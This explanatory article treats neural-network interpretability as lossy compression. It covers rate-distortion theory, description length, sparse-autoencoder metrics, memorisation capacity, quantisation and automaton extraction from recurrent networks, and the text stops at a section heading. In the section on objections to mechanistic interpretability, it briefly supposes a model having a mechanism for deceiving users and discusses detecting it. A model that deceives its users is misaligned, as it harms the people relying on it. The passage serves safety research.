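# Lossy summaries of neural networks: what compact descriptions of weights and activations preserve and what they lose

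## What a summary of a network is and how its losses are measured

A neural network is a function built from a list of numbers called weights, or parameters. Training adjusts the weights until the network does its task well, and after that they stay fixed. The network combines each input with the weights to compute a second set of numbers, the activations, and then an output. Research models can have a few dozen weights, but large language models have billions, and nobody can read a list that long and say what the network will do. Interpretability, the branch of AI research that tries to explain what happens inside networks, therefore replaces the numbers with something shorter, such as a diagram, a program or a paragraph of English.

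Nearly all of these replacements are lossy summaries, meaning no one can recover the original exactly from them. A JPEG photograph is lossy in the same sense, but a viewer can look at it and decide whether the loss matters. Researchers cannot judge a summary of a network by looking at it, so they have to measure what was lost, and different measures can lead to very different conclusions about the same summary.

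### The parts of a transformer

Today's language models are transformers, which alternate two kinds of computation over a sequence of text. GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019 and researchers still study, is small enough that its parts are easy to examine.

Text enters the model as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary of 50,257 in GPT-2. The model looks up each token's embedding, a list of 768 numbers, in a table and adds another list that encodes the token's position. The sum is the starting value of the residual stream, a running total that the model keeps for every position in the text. Twelve blocks then run in turn, each computing something from the total and adding the result back in.

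A block has two parts. Attention moves information between positions: for each token it scores the tokens up to that point, converts the scores into proportions that sum to one, and mixes in information from those positions accordingly. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) works on one position at a time. It multiplies the 768 numbers by a matrix, passes each result through a nonlinear function, and multiplies by a second matrix to get back to 768. Ahead of both parts sits layer norm, which subtracts the mean of the 768 numbers, divides by their standard deviation and applies a learned scale and shift. With x for the stream and LN for layer norm, one block computes

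x ← x + Attention(LN(x)), then x ← x + MLP(LN(x)).

Layer norm makes it harder to describe the parts of a model separately. It divides by the spread of the whole list of numbers, so the effect of any one contribution depends on all the others. After the last block, the model turns the stream into a score for every token in the vocabulary, then turns the scores into probabilities for the next token.

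A summary can describe a network's weights, its activations on one input, or its input-output behaviour. GPT-2 small has about 124 million weights, and a summary of them covers every input. Its activations on one input are 768 numbers per token at each point along the residual stream. A summary of input-output behaviour describes which outputs follow which inputs and leaves out everything in between. The weights determine both the activations and the behaviour, but the reverse does not hold. For example, shuffling the neurons inside an MLP, along with the matching rows and columns of its matrices, changes the weights without changing the behaviour.

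### Rate and distortion

The theory of lossy description goes back to Claude Shannon's *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1948). Shannon noted that a continuously varying quantity takes infinitely many binary digits to specify exactly, and that in practice people only want it to within some tolerance. The useful question is how many bits a given tolerance costs. The number of bits is the rate. The error is the distortion, averaged over whatever the source tends to produce. The smallest rate that keeps the distortion at or below D is the rate-distortion function:

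R(D) = min I(X; X̂), over all reconstructions X̂ with average distortion at most D.

Here I(X; X̂) is the mutual information, the number of bits by which knowing the reconstruction reduces uncertainty about the original. Shannon proved that no code can go below this rate, and that a code can come as close to it as desired by encoding long stretches of data together. Whoever applies the theory chooses the error measure. Shannon's examples include the mean squared difference for continuous signals and the fraction of incorrect symbols for discrete data.

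For a single number drawn from a Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution with variance σ², and squared error as the distortion, the answer is a short formula. Tohfa and McQuinn (2026), in *Two bits about lossy compression*, a paper on storing cosmological simulations, give the derivation. Before any message arrives, the uncertainty about the number is ½ log₂(2πeσ²) bits. Afterwards only the error is uncertain. Its mean square is at most D, and no distribution with that variance is more uncertain than a Gaussian, so at most ½ log₂(2πeD) bits remain. The message must supply at least the difference:

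R(D) = ½ log₂(σ²/D) for D below σ², and zero otherwise.

Keeping 75% of the variance means D = σ²/4, which requires ½ log₂ 4 = 1 bit per number. Keeping 99% means D = σ²/100 and takes about 3.3 bits. Each additional bit cuts the squared error to a quarter of its previous value. If the 768 activations for one token at one point in GPT-2's residual stream were independent Gaussians of equal variance, describing them would take 768 bits at 75% and about 2,550 bits at 99%.

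Real activations meet none of those conditions. Shannon also showed that other distributions with the same variance need no more bits than the Gaussian formula gives. Practical codes use slightly more bits than the theoretical minimum. According to Tohfa and McQuinn, rounding each number separately adds about a quarter of a bit per number at fine precision. Unequal variances matter more. When variances differ, the code that uses the fewest bits sets an error level, describes each direction whose variance exceeds that level just precisely enough to bring its error down to it, and uses no bits on the other directions. *Rate-Distortion-Perception Tradeoff for Gaussian Vector Sources* (2024) notes that when few enough bits are available, only the directions with the largest variance get any.

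### Why the decoder counts

A message is short only if the receiver already has the means to read it. The minimum description length principle, which Jorma Rissanen introduced in 1978, builds this into the bookkeeping. Grünwald, in *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle*, states the simplest version: among candidate hypotheses H for some data D (the data here, not the distortion), choose the one that minimises

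L(H) + L(D | H),

the bits needed to state the hypothesis plus the bits needed to state the data with its help. The standard example is fitting a curve. Some polynomial passes exactly through any n points, which brings the second term down to nothing, but it may need n coefficients, and stating those can cost as much as stating the points. A simpler curve that misses every point slightly usually has the smaller total.

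Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, apply the same accounting to activations. Their total is the length of the code for each activation plus the length of the decoder that turns codes back into activations. For GPT-2 they consider a sparse autoencoder, a learned dictionary of directions of which only a few are active at a time. With 65 active entries out of 25,000, each needing 7 bits for its strength and about 14.6 bits to say which entry it is, the code comes to 1,405 bits per token. Sending the 768 numbers directly at 7 bits each takes 5,376. (The comparison flatters the dictionary somewhat, since it captured only 93% of the variance.)

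The dictionary, though, holds 25,000 × 768 = 19.2 million numbers, or about 134 million bits at the same precision. At 3,971 bits saved per token, the savings exceed the size of the dictionary only after about 34,000 tokens, or roughly 25,000 words of English, which is far more than a single paragraph.

The paper's extreme case shows what happens when the decoder's size isn't counted. If the dictionary contains every possible activation, one needs to send only the entry's number. For GPT-2 on sequences of 128 tokens, the formula above gives about 2,000 bits for a perfect reconstruction, well below what the raw numbers take. (The paper prints 13,993, apparently from multiplying two terms that its formula adds.) But the dictionary would need 50,257 to the power of 128 rows, so it would repeat the data rather than summarize it.

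Some measures of a summary's size leave out the decoder. *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* (Mencattini, Montagna and Locatello, 2026) assumes that sender and receiver have agreed on the decoder beforehand, and takes the number of active features as the rate. This is reasonable for comparing dictionaries of the same size over many inputs, but risky when the encoder or decoder could itself store the information that the code is supposed to carry. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar failure in learning theory, where a popular measure of compression ignored how the encoder, the map from inputs to codes, depended on its training data. An encoder that had memorised the training set was therefore rated as highly compressive.

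Counting everything still does not give a unique number. Grünwald warns that the same hypothesis can be long in one code and short in another, and when an explanation is in English, part of the decoder is the reader's own knowledge. In *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026) accept that an explanation's complexity depends on the reader. They also propose changing the sum by fixing the tolerable error first and then looking for the simplest explanation within it. This is possible because a network is available in full and without noise, whereas a scientist with noisy data has to trade fit against simplicity.

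### Measures of loss

The measure that takes the least compute is the fraction of variance explained (FVE), which is calculated from the activations alone. It is 1 minus the squared reconstruction error divided by the variance of the activations. A perfect reconstruction has an FVE of 1, and using the average activation as every reconstruction gives an FVE of 0. Directions in which the activations vary more count more toward FVE, regardless of how the rest of the network uses them.

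Other measures are computed from the network's output after the reconstruction is put back into it. For language models, the usual one is cross-entropy loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token, averaged over a text. A damaging summary normally raises this loss. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence compares the original network's probabilities directly with those of the version with the summary, without using the true next token. If the two networks give token i the probabilities pᵢ and qᵢ respectively, the divergence is the sum of pᵢ log(pᵢ/qᵢ) over all tokens, which is zero only when the two sets of probabilities are identical.

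A summary can improve the loss while changing the network's predictions. Suppose the original gives the correct token a probability of 0.6 and one alternative 0.4, and the summary shifts these to 0.9 and 0.1. The loss on that token falls from 0.74 bits to 0.15, but the KL divergence is 0.45 bits because the summary no longer behaves like the network. *Prisma* (2025), which presents a toolkit for studying vision models, reports that swapping in reconstructed activations lowered the model's loss at some layers, and suggests that the reconstruction removes noise. Removing noise may improve accuracy, but a description of the network should include its noise and mistakes.

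Match accuracy, the share of inputs on which the summary and the network give the same answer, is a cruder measure. In the example just given it would be perfect, since both versions rank the same token first. It also needs a baseline, because random guessing between two equally common answers scores 50%. And it can hide rare behaviour. If a network does something unusual on one input in a thousand, a summary that omits this behaviour can still match the network on 99.9% of inputs.

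Raw losses are hard to interpret, so many papers rescale them. One popular score, loss recovered, takes as its floor the loss after someone sets the activations at that layer to zero. *Beyond Redundancy* (2025) writes it as

(L_zero − L_reconstructed) / (L_zero − L_original).

Zeroing a layer of the residual stream damages the model so badly that almost any reconstruction scores well by comparison. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) suggested measuring instead how much training compute a language model would need to match the loss of the model running on the reconstructions. They had trained a dictionary of 16 million features on GPT-4's activations. It recovered 98.2% of the loss relative to zeroing, but GPT-4 running on its reconstructions was only about as good as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute.

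Both figures are correct. In an invented example where zeroing raises a loss from 2 to 10, a recovery of 98.2% leaves the loss at 2.14. In language modelling, removing the last 0.1 or so of loss can take an enormous amount of extra training. Pretraining compute recovered gives a less flattering result and is probably the less misleading measure for large models, but it requires a curve relating loss to compute, which outsiders may not have.

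Ablation removes or overwrites part of a network to see whether the output changes. Overwriting the parts a summary mentions tests whether they are needed, and overwriting everything else tests whether they are enough. The result also depends on the replacement value. Zero may be a value that never occurs there in normal use, in which case some of the damage comes from the unusual value itself. Substituting the average, or a value from another input, usually disrupts the network less.

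### When the measures conflict

An artificial example shows how much these measures can differ. An activation has two independent Gaussian components, A and B, both with mean zero. A has variance 99 and B has variance 1. The output is "yes" if B is positive and "no" if B is negative.

A summary that records A exactly and drops B has a squared error of 1 out of a total variance of 100, so its FVE is 0.99, but it predicts the output no better than chance. A summary that records only the sign of B, which takes a single bit, predicts the output correctly every time, even though the best reconstruction from that bit has an FVE of about 0.006.

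Better compression does not fix this. By the rule for unequal variances, the most efficient squared-error code for this activation assigns all its bits to A and none to B at any FVE up to 0.98, where it uses about 3.3 bits. Ablation would expose the problem, because replacing A with its value from another input changes no outputs, while replacing B changes half of them.

Language models have directions like A. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a repair for a few enormous activations that dominate the variance. The repair removes the direction of greatest variance, trains the dictionary on what is left, and adds the removed direction back before the model continues. Unexplained variance in the rest of the activation fell in every model tested, by between 0.8% and 33.9%. Unlike A in the toy case, the dominant direction serves a purpose in the model, so it could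 not be discarded permanently.

FVE and output loss also conflict in cases that weren't contrived. *ReSAE* (2026) compares two kinds of dictionary at four layers of Pythia-1.4B, an open language model. The newer kind explained less variance at every setting, but it gave lower cross-entropy when each layer's reconstruction started from intact activations (2.398 at best, against 2.260 for the untouched model). When errors from one layer passed on to the next, the older kind did better with very few active features and the newer kind did better with 160 or more.

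### Behavioural and mechanistic faithfulness

A summary can score perfectly on every output measure and still misdescribe how the network works. For example, a table of all 10,000 sums of two whole numbers from 0 to 99 matches the outputs of a network that has learned to add, on those inputs. But the table describes none of the network's steps and has no entry for 100 + 7.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, distinguish behavioural faithfulness from explanatory faithfulness, which others call mechanistic faithfulness. An explanation is behaviourally faithful if it produces the same outputs as the network. To be explanatorily faithful, the intermediate values it gives for each layer should also be close to the network's actual activations, over some stated distribution of inputs. Brevity is a separate property. They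 remark that a zip file compresses its contents well but does not obviously help anyone understand them.

Matching layer by layer is a natural definition, but it assumes that layers are the right units. Gauderis and colleagues doubt this, because the same computation can often be spread over several layers or collapsed into fewer. They ask instead that an explanation be detailed enough to rebuild each component it describes to within a chosen tolerance. If every component is rebuilt exactly, so is the whole. Allowing a tolerance weakens this guarantee, because small errors in one component feed into the next and can grow.

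Both definitions depend on a set of inputs and a way of measuring distance. The set may include inputs on which the experimenter has altered the activations, which allows ablation to test claims about mechanism as well as importance. An explanation that assigns a step to direction B implies that the output will change in a particular way when B changes. The adding table has no intermediate steps and so implies no such change, which means that these experiments cannot provide evidence for it.

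## How many bits a network's weights hold and how coarsely they can be rounded

A file of a network's weights describes it completely, but the length of the file is an upper limit on how much information the network holds. Language models commonly store each weight as a 16-bit number, so a billion weights take up 2 gigabytes, but some of those bits may have no effect on the model's output. Researchers have tested this by measuring how much arbitrary data a network can memorise, and by rounding its weights more and more coarsely until its behaviour changes.

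### Measuring capacity with random strings

A model that predicts a sentence well may have memorised it, or it may just have learned English. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) removed this ambiguity in *How much do language models memorize?* by training models on random strings. These contain no pattern to learn, so a model can only predict them from memory.

Each string had 64 tokens, drawn with equal probability from a vocabulary of 2,048. Specifying one token takes log₂ 2048 = 11 bits, so a string carries 704. After training, the researchers worked out how many bits the same strings would take to encode with the model's help. Arithmetic coding, a standard compression method, spends about −log₂ p bits on a string to which the model gives probability p. The number of bits memorised is therefore the saving, summed over the training strings x:

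M = Σ (704 + log₂ p(x)).

The saving ranges from zero bits, for a model that has learned nothing and spreads its probability evenly, to all 704 bits of each training string, for a model that recalls every string perfectly and gives it a probability of 1.

The researchers repeated this with larger and larger datasets. Models memorised the small datasets completely, but beyond a certain dataset size the number of bits memorised stopped rising. That plateau is the model's capacity. One model with 6.86 million parameters levelled off at about 25 million bits, enough for some 36,000 strings. Across GPT-style models, capacity was 3.5 to 3.6 bits per parameter. Storing the weights at 32 bits instead of 16 raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter, so most of the added bits held no data.

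The study covered models of up to 1.5 billion parameters, but the models trained on random strings had only 100,000 to 20 million, so applying 3.6 bits per parameter to a large model is an extrapolation. The researchers trained the largest models on ordinary text to test whether an outsider could tell which passages a model had seen.

### Why the estimates differ

In 2024 Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li used invented biographies to estimate capacity at about 2 bits per parameter. *Linger and Lose* (Paudel and Sheshappanavar, 2026) describes and reuses their method. Each made-up person has six attributes, such as an employer and a birth city, drawn from lists of known length. A birth date, for instance, combines one of 12 months, 28 days and 200 years, which comes to about 16 bits. The count covers only names and attributes, not whatever the model stores about the wording of the biographies,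 which may partly explain why the figure is lower.

Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, found a much lower figure, 0.785 bits per parameter. They too used random data, but their models had only about 5,500 to 21,000 parameters. Their models had to learn one 6.8-bit label per example, whereas those of Morris and colleagues had to learn every token of a string. Song and Ye also trained with dropout, which randomly switches off some activations, and strong weight decay, which pulls weights toward zero. Both hinder memorisation and probably account for some of the gap.

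The number of bits stored per parameter also depends on training time. In *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, Tan, Du and Feng (2026) trained all the weights of a 2.2-million-parameter model on random strings. The model stored 3.04 bits per parameter after 16,000 steps, 3.62 after 64,000 and 3.95 after 256,000. They also tested adapters, which are small sets of extra weights trained while the rest of the model stays frozen. With about 37,000 trainable weights in each case, an adapter on the MLP layers stored 3.06 bits per weight and one on the attention layers stored 2.03.

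In their oddest result, an adapter on a frozen network with random weights stored only 0.71 bits per weight. Adding a single trainable number that scaled the network's output scores raised this to 3.23. Without the scaling, the network couldn't give any token a probability above about 2%, so the adapter couldn't produce confident recall.

All of these numbers measure what was stored and retrieved under a particular training procedure. Morris and colleagues call theirs a lower bound because training is not guaranteed to find the best possible weights.

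### From capacity to the length of a description

At 3.6 bits per parameter, a model with a billion parameters can hold 3.6 billion bits, or 450 megabytes. A written report of 30 kilobytes, roughly 5,000 words, is 15,000 times smaller.

If someone has filled the model with random strings, no complete description of it can be much shorter than 450 megabytes, because the description must contain enough information to recover the strings. Language is full of regularities, so a model trained on it may have a much shorter description. Nobody knows how short, and no general procedure can compute the shortest description of an arbitrary object.

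Memorising the answers to an arithmetic task can take far more bits than stating the rule that produces them. Song and Ye's main task was division modulo a prime, in which results wrap around as on a clock. For the prime 113, they estimated that memorising the 6,328 training answers as arbitrary labels would take about 43,000 bits, whereas the rule fits on one line. For several primes, the smallest models that mastered the task were slightly smaller than the estimated size needed to memorise the training answers.

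Facts are harder to compress. The founding year of an obscure university can't be derived from other facts stored in a model, and specifying one year between 1500 and 2025 takes about 9 bits. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) uses 1,400 questions of this sort, ranging from well-known facts to very obscure ones. Across 93 open models with 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, the logarithm of a model's parameter count accounted for 91% of the variation in scores. Newer models did no better than older ones of the same size, even though reasoning ability per parameter has been doubling about every three and a half months, according to an estimate Li cites.

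This is a correlation, and the questions were chosen to resist compression. Still, it suggests that an accurate description of a large language model must either list a very large number of facts or omit most of them. Omitting them may be acceptable, since someone can explain how a library's catalogue works without listing every entry.

One change in behaviour can take very few bits. Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, used reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers, to adjust a 7.6-billion-parameter model through just 13 trainable numbers. The update is 26 bytes long. It raised the model's average on six mathematics benchmarks from 40.3% to 50.1%, while retraining every weight reached 55.2%. (The paper's headline result is a rise from 76% to 91% on grade-school word problems, but one of its tables puts the untrained model at 88.2%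 on that test.)

Those 26 bytes are useless without the frozen model, which serves as the decoder. They most likely bring out a skill the model already had, and a full account of the skill would have to include the parts of the model that carry it out. But they show that the difference between two versions of a model can have a very short description even when neither version does.

### How few bits preserve behaviour

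Quantisation replaces each weight with the nearest of a few allowed values. Four bits allow 16 values, three bits allow eight and two bits allow four. In a simple version, software splits the weights into groups and stores one scale per group and a small integer per weight. With a scale of 0.05, a weight of 0.237 becomes the integer 5, which decodes to 0.25. At four bits per weight, a model with 8 billion weights shrinks from 16 gigabytes to about 4.

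Zhou, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Quantization Degradation in Large Language Models*, tested 76 quantised configurations on 11 benchmarks. They report retention, the share of the original model's score above random guessing that the quantised model keeps. The table shows their results for three sizes of Qwen3, an open family of models, quantised with a common method called GPTQ.

| Bits per weight | 0.6 billion parameters | 4 billion | 14 billion |
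|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 100.7% | 100.1% | 100.1% |
| 4 | 70.8% | 95.4% | 98.1% |
| 3 | 30.6% | 72.4% | 87.9% |
| 2 | 6.3% | 2.5% | 8.4% |

Four bits per weight are usually enough for the larger models, but two bits ruin all of them. At three bits, the loss depends on the type of task and the rounding method. The 4-billion-parameter model kept 85% of its performance on commonsense questions but only about 66% on knowledge and on reasoning. Llama-3-8B at three bits kept 39% of its performance with plain rounding and 88.5% with SPQR, which stores the most sensitive weights more precisely.

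Zhou and colleagues trace these differences to how closely the rounding errors align with the activations that a task produces. An error does little harm if the alignment is weak and a great deal if it is strong. Later layers can then shrink or amplify the error, and larger models amplify it less. So the average error in the weights, like the fraction of variance explained in activations, only partly predicts the damage.

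Average scores can also hide changes in how a model reaches its answers. *Quantization Inflates Reasoning* (2026) reports that low-bit reasoning models often keep their accuracy but write longer chains of reasoning. Accuracy falls mostly on long, difficult problems, such as those in the AIME25 mathematics competition, where small errors can build up over many steps. *Extreme Low-Bit Inference in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that the structure of the reasoning breaks down at two bits.

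Rounding can damage memorised facts more than it lowers benchmark scores. Allen-Zhu and Li found that rounding to 8 bits preserved the facts in their biography models, but rounding to 4 bits lost more than half. A 4-bit weight has room for 2 bits of facts, but ordinary training doesn't store facts in a way that survives rounding this coarse. The biography models were also filled to capacity, so they may have tolerated rounding less well than the models in the benchmark tests.

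Paudel and Sheshappanavar asked whether training at low precision from the start would help. They compared ternary models, in which most weights can take only three values, with 16-bit models of the same size. The ternary models kept 36% of the 16-bit capacity at 2.5 million parameters and 6% at 50 million. This decline was hard to see in the prediction loss. Between 2.5 and 25 million parameters, the capacity gap grew from 2.7-fold to 11.1-fold, but the ratio of the models' perplexities (the exponential of the loss) rose only from 1.39 to 1.58.

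The researchers examined collapsed 25-million-parameter models and found nearly all the damage in the birth month, which the models had never learned to predict. Their predictions of it became much worse than chance, and the capacity formula subtracts that error from the credit for facts the models still knew. The 6% figure therefore doesn't mean that the models had lost 94% of the facts. A different learning-rate schedule raised ternary capacity 4.3-fold at 50 million parameters, so the limit of three values per weight can't be the only cause of the low capacity.

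### Accurate descriptions that explain nothing

A good 4-bit model does well on most of the criteria for a summary. It is a discrete code a quarter as long as the original, and its outputs usually agree with the original's. It is also largely faithful to the original's mechanism, because each layer still performs nearly the same calculation. But a person who wants to understand how the model works still has billions of numbers to read. Discrete symbols help when there are few enough to follow, as when integer codes for a small recurrent network's hidden states become the states of an automaton.

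The training recipe, which consists of the code, the random seed and a pointer to the data, can be much shorter. For someone who already has the data, it might take up a few kilobytes, and rerunning it would reproduce the weights exactly if the hardware behaved identically. But when Song and Ye repeated 200 of their runs on a different type of processor, eight came out differently. For someone without the data, the message would have to include it and would be far longer. Morris and colleagues mention a model that takes up about 32 gigabytes and was trained on about 7 terabytes of text, more than 200 times its size.

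Even with an exact recipe for training a network, someone would have to train it and then study it to learn how it adds two numbers or when it will refuse a request. Gauderis and colleagues acknowledge that standard measures of an explanation's complexity assume unlimited computing power and so model people poorly. An explanation has to be short, and a person has to be able to work out its consequences in a reasonable time.

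### The objection that large models cannot be compressed into anything a person can grasp

Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025), in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, argue that the whole project of explaining large models part by part is probably hopeless. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. An advanced model's abilities are in its weights, which fill terabytes.
2. A person can only work with an explanation that fits in short-term memory, which means about a paragraph, or less than a kilobyte.
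3. If a paragraph could capture the model's behaviour, the model itself could probably be orders of magnitude smaller, and nobody would have needed such a complex system.
4. Any explanation short enough to grasp therefore omits a great deal, including the unusual cases that no simple rule covers. Those are often where the risks are.

Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said in 2018 that if simple rules could pick out a pedestrian in an image, the problem would have been solved long ago.

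The weights file is larger than the information it holds, but correcting for this changes little. A terabyte of 16-bit weights is 500 billion parameters, which at 3.6 bits each could hold 225 gigabytes, still 225 million times a kilobyte.

The kilobyte limit is easier to dispute. Engineers can maintain software too large for any of them to remember, because they can look up one part at a time. An explanation of a model could be as long as an encyclopedia if it were organised so that each question had a short answer, and AI systems could do much of the writing and searching. But this only works if the parts can be understood separately, which may not be true of a neural network.

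A short explanation of a model doesn't have to replace the model. In *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, a series of forum posts, the interpretability researcher Bushnaq compares understanding a model to a 17th-century scholar studying a Toyota Corolla. The scholar needs to learn how a combustion engine works before needing a blueprint of every plate and cable. Bushnaq likewise wants to know how a machine could talk at all, ideally from a sketch of a program that a person could write by hand.

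Several people who replied to Bushnaq doubted that such a sketch exists. One suspected that language models are mostly a vast collection of rules of thumb with no central principle. Another argued that a question as broad as how GPT-4 talks may be impossible to answer without accurately describing arbitrary parts of the model. Someone suggested first trying models with only millions of parameters that write simple children's stories. That would be a fair test, since failure there would make success on a frontier model hard to believe.

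Models' skills, at least, have also turned out to be more compressible than the objection implies. Li notes that a 7-billion-parameter model from 2026 can match a 70-billion-parameter one from 2023 on some standard benchmarks, so the older model evidently didn't need its full size to perform as it did on those tests. But the smaller model is still an opaque network, and far larger than a one-paragraph description.

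Ayonrinde and Jaburi start from the hypothesis that networks contain implicit explanations that people can extract and understand. Hendrycks and Hiscott call the existence of processes that people can grasp an assumption. They are right that nobody has established it for large models, but the opposite view is also an assumption. Capacity measurements can't settle this disagreement, because they measure how much a network can store, not how much of its behaviour follows from a few principles.

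*Embodied Explainability and Ontological Obstacles* (2026) warns that to make a large model intelligible, researchers have to divide it into human-made categories whose boundaries may not match the model's own organisation. Current methods also leave large error terms for whatever the categories fail to capture. A short explanation can therefore be misleading as well as incomplete.

The point about unusual cases is the hardest to answer. Hendrycks and Hiscott cite a 2023 DeepMind study of the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla. The researchers spent months finding a group of components involved in one task, but those components did less well when the task's format changed slightly. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) concedes that mechanistic explanations are often incomplete, and that it is hard to tell whether an identified computation is sufficient or is one of several doing the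 same job. Most methods for finding such computations explain the choice of a single token, while the behaviours that matter for safety can unfold over thousands of tokens.

A summary that drops rare cases can still help researchers show that a model has a mechanism for deceiving users, because they need to find only one and can ignore most of the network. But such a summary is nearly worthless for showing that the model has no such mechanism, since that requires accounting for everything that could contain one.

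Hendrycks and Hiscott prefer to work from the top down, as meteorologists do when they forecast weather without tracking molecules. They favour representation engineering, which looks for patterns across many neurons that correspond to traits such as honesty, then strengthens or suppresses them without having to explain the whole model. But a pattern that tracks honesty on a set of test prompts is a very short summary of a large network, and it too could fail on untested cases.

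## Turning recurrent networks into finite automata and Python programs

Some small networks do turn out to follow rules that fit on a page. The best-studied cases are recurrent neural networks (RNNs), which read a sequence one symbol at a time and carry a memory forward. The memory is a list of numbers called the hidden state. At step t the network combines the previous hidden state with the new symbol, then computes an output from the result:

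hₜ = f(hₜ₋₁, xₜ), yₜ = g(hₜ).

The functions f and g contain the weights and stay the same at every step, so any information the network keeps about earlier symbols has to be in the hidden state.

A finite automaton does the same job with a memory that can take only a limited number of values, called states. It has a start state, a table giving the next state for every combination of state and symbol, and an output for each state, often just "accept" or "reject". Van Rossem and Saxe (2025), in *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks*, study the task of reporting whether a string of bits has contained an odd number of 1s so far. An automaton for this task needs two states, even and odd. Reading a 1 switches the state, and reading a 0 leaves it unchanged. The four table entries and two outputs take one bit each, so the whole description is six bits long.

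Every RNN on a real computer is trivially a finite automaton. A hidden state of D numbers at k bits each can take at most 2^(kD) values, so an automaton with that many states can reproduce the network exactly, as *Transformers are Inherently Succinct* (2025) points out. For 100 numbers at 16 bits each, the number of states has 482 digits. Researchers therefore look for a far smaller automaton that behaves the same way, or nearly so.

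### Dividing the hidden states into cells

*On Computability, Learnability and Extractability of Finite State Machines* (Marzouk, 2020) describes the procedure that most early methods followed. They ran the network on many strings and recorded its hidden states. They then divided the space of hidden states into cells, treated each cell as one state of the automaton, and recorded which cell the network moved to from each cell on each symbol. Finally, they merged states that no further input could tell apart, which a standard algorithm does quickly. The procedure relies on the hypothesis that when a network is trained on a simple enough task, its hidden states form clusters that match the states of an automaton for that task.

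In 1996 Omlin and Giles made the cells by cutting the range of each hidden number into q equal intervals, which gives q^D cells for D hidden numbers. Their networks had eight hidden numbers, so cutting each range in two gave only 256 cells. With 50 hidden numbers, the same cut would give about a million billion.

In *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2018) tried this grid on networks that had learned to accept the same strings as ten-state automata. After 1,000 seconds the method hadn't finished, and it had often produced more than 60,000 states. The unfinished automata were often more than 99% accurate on the strings they covered, but they covered almost no strings of length 1,000.

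A summary of that size is longer than the network. A table for 60,000 states and three letters takes about 2.9 million bits. The smallest of these networks had roughly 24,000 weights, or 750,000 bits at 32 bits each.

Clustering limits the number of states. The usual algorithm, k-means, assigns each hidden state to the nearest of a preset number of cluster centres. But two hidden states in the same cluster may move to different clusters after the same input symbol, and the automaton's table allows only one destination for each cluster and symbol. The common fix is to use the most frequent destination.

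An invented example shows what this vote can lose. A network tracks whether a string has more 1s than 0s by adding 0.01 to a single hidden number for each 1 and subtracting 0.01 for each 0. One cell covers the nine values from −0.04 to 0.04, all equally common. When a 1 arrives, eight of the nine values stay in the cell and only 0.04 leaves it. The majority vote is therefore to stay, for a 0 as well as a 1, so the automaton never leaves its start state. Narrower cells would help with short strings but would bring back the huge number of states, and no finite automaton can do this task for strings of every length.

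### Queries and counterexamples

Weiss and colleagues used the L* algorithm rather than fixing the cells in advance. L*, which Dana Angluin published in 1987, learns an automaton through two kinds of query. A membership query tests whether a given string belongs to the language, and running the network answers it. An equivalence query tests whether a proposed automaton is correct. If it isn't, the answer must include a string on which the automaton fails.

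Answering the second kind exactly is probably intractable, so the researchers approximated it. They compared L*'s proposed automaton with a cruder one built from cells of the network's hidden space, starting with a single cell that covers all of it. Suppose two strings, *u* and *v*, lead the network to the same cell but the proposed automaton to different states. L* never proposes redundant states, so some ending *s* makes its automaton accept one of the strings *us* and *vs* and reject the other. The cruder automaton accepts both or rejects both. At least one of the automata is wrong, and running the network on *us* and *vs* shows which. If the proposed automaton misclassifies a string, L* receives that string as a counterexample and revises its proposal. If the network treats the two strings differently, the cell is too coarse and a classifier splits it.

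This worked well on simple languages. The method recovered the correct automaton for all seven Tomita grammars, a benchmark set of small languages over two symbols, in under two seconds each. Weiss and colleagues also trained 54 networks on randomly generated automata, and for 36 of them the method recovered the exact language the network was trained on within 30 seconds. A ten-state automaton over three letters takes only about 110 bits to write down.

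The method also exposed errors that ordinary testing had missed. One network had learned to recognise simple email addresses, with 100% accuracy on 40,000 training strings and 2,000 test strings. Within seconds, the extraction found that it accepted "25.net" and "2hs.net", which have no @ sign. It didn't find a short description of the network, though. After about three minutes L* proposed an automaton with 134 states, which was close to random even on the training strings. The researchers suspect that no small automaton could represent what this network had learned. (K-means produced an automaton that rejected everything.)

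Extraction gave a more useful partial summary for networks trained on balanced parentheses. No finite automaton can handle every depth of nesting, but each one that L* proposed was correct up to some depth, and each counterexample raised that depth by one. The final automata handled eight levels and agreed with the networks on 99.98% of the training strings. When counterexamples came from random sampling instead, the automata reached only two or three levels and agreed on 87% and 94%. Even the better automata are not a reliable guide to the networks' behavior beyond eight levels, although the training strings went down to 11.

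Agreement between the two automata doesn't prove that either matches the network. In *Distance and Equivalence between Finite State Machines and Recurrent Neural Networks*, Marzouk and de la Higuera (2020) proved that for a broad class of RNNs that assign probabilities to strings, no algorithm can always decide whether a network and a probabilistic automaton are equivalent. Their proof uses networks that can simulate any computer program, so a general equivalence test would also solve the halting problem, which no algorithm can do. These networks need hidden values of unlimited precision. At fixed precision, an algorithm can decide equivalence in principle, but it may have to check an astronomical number of hidden states.

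### How hidden states merge during training

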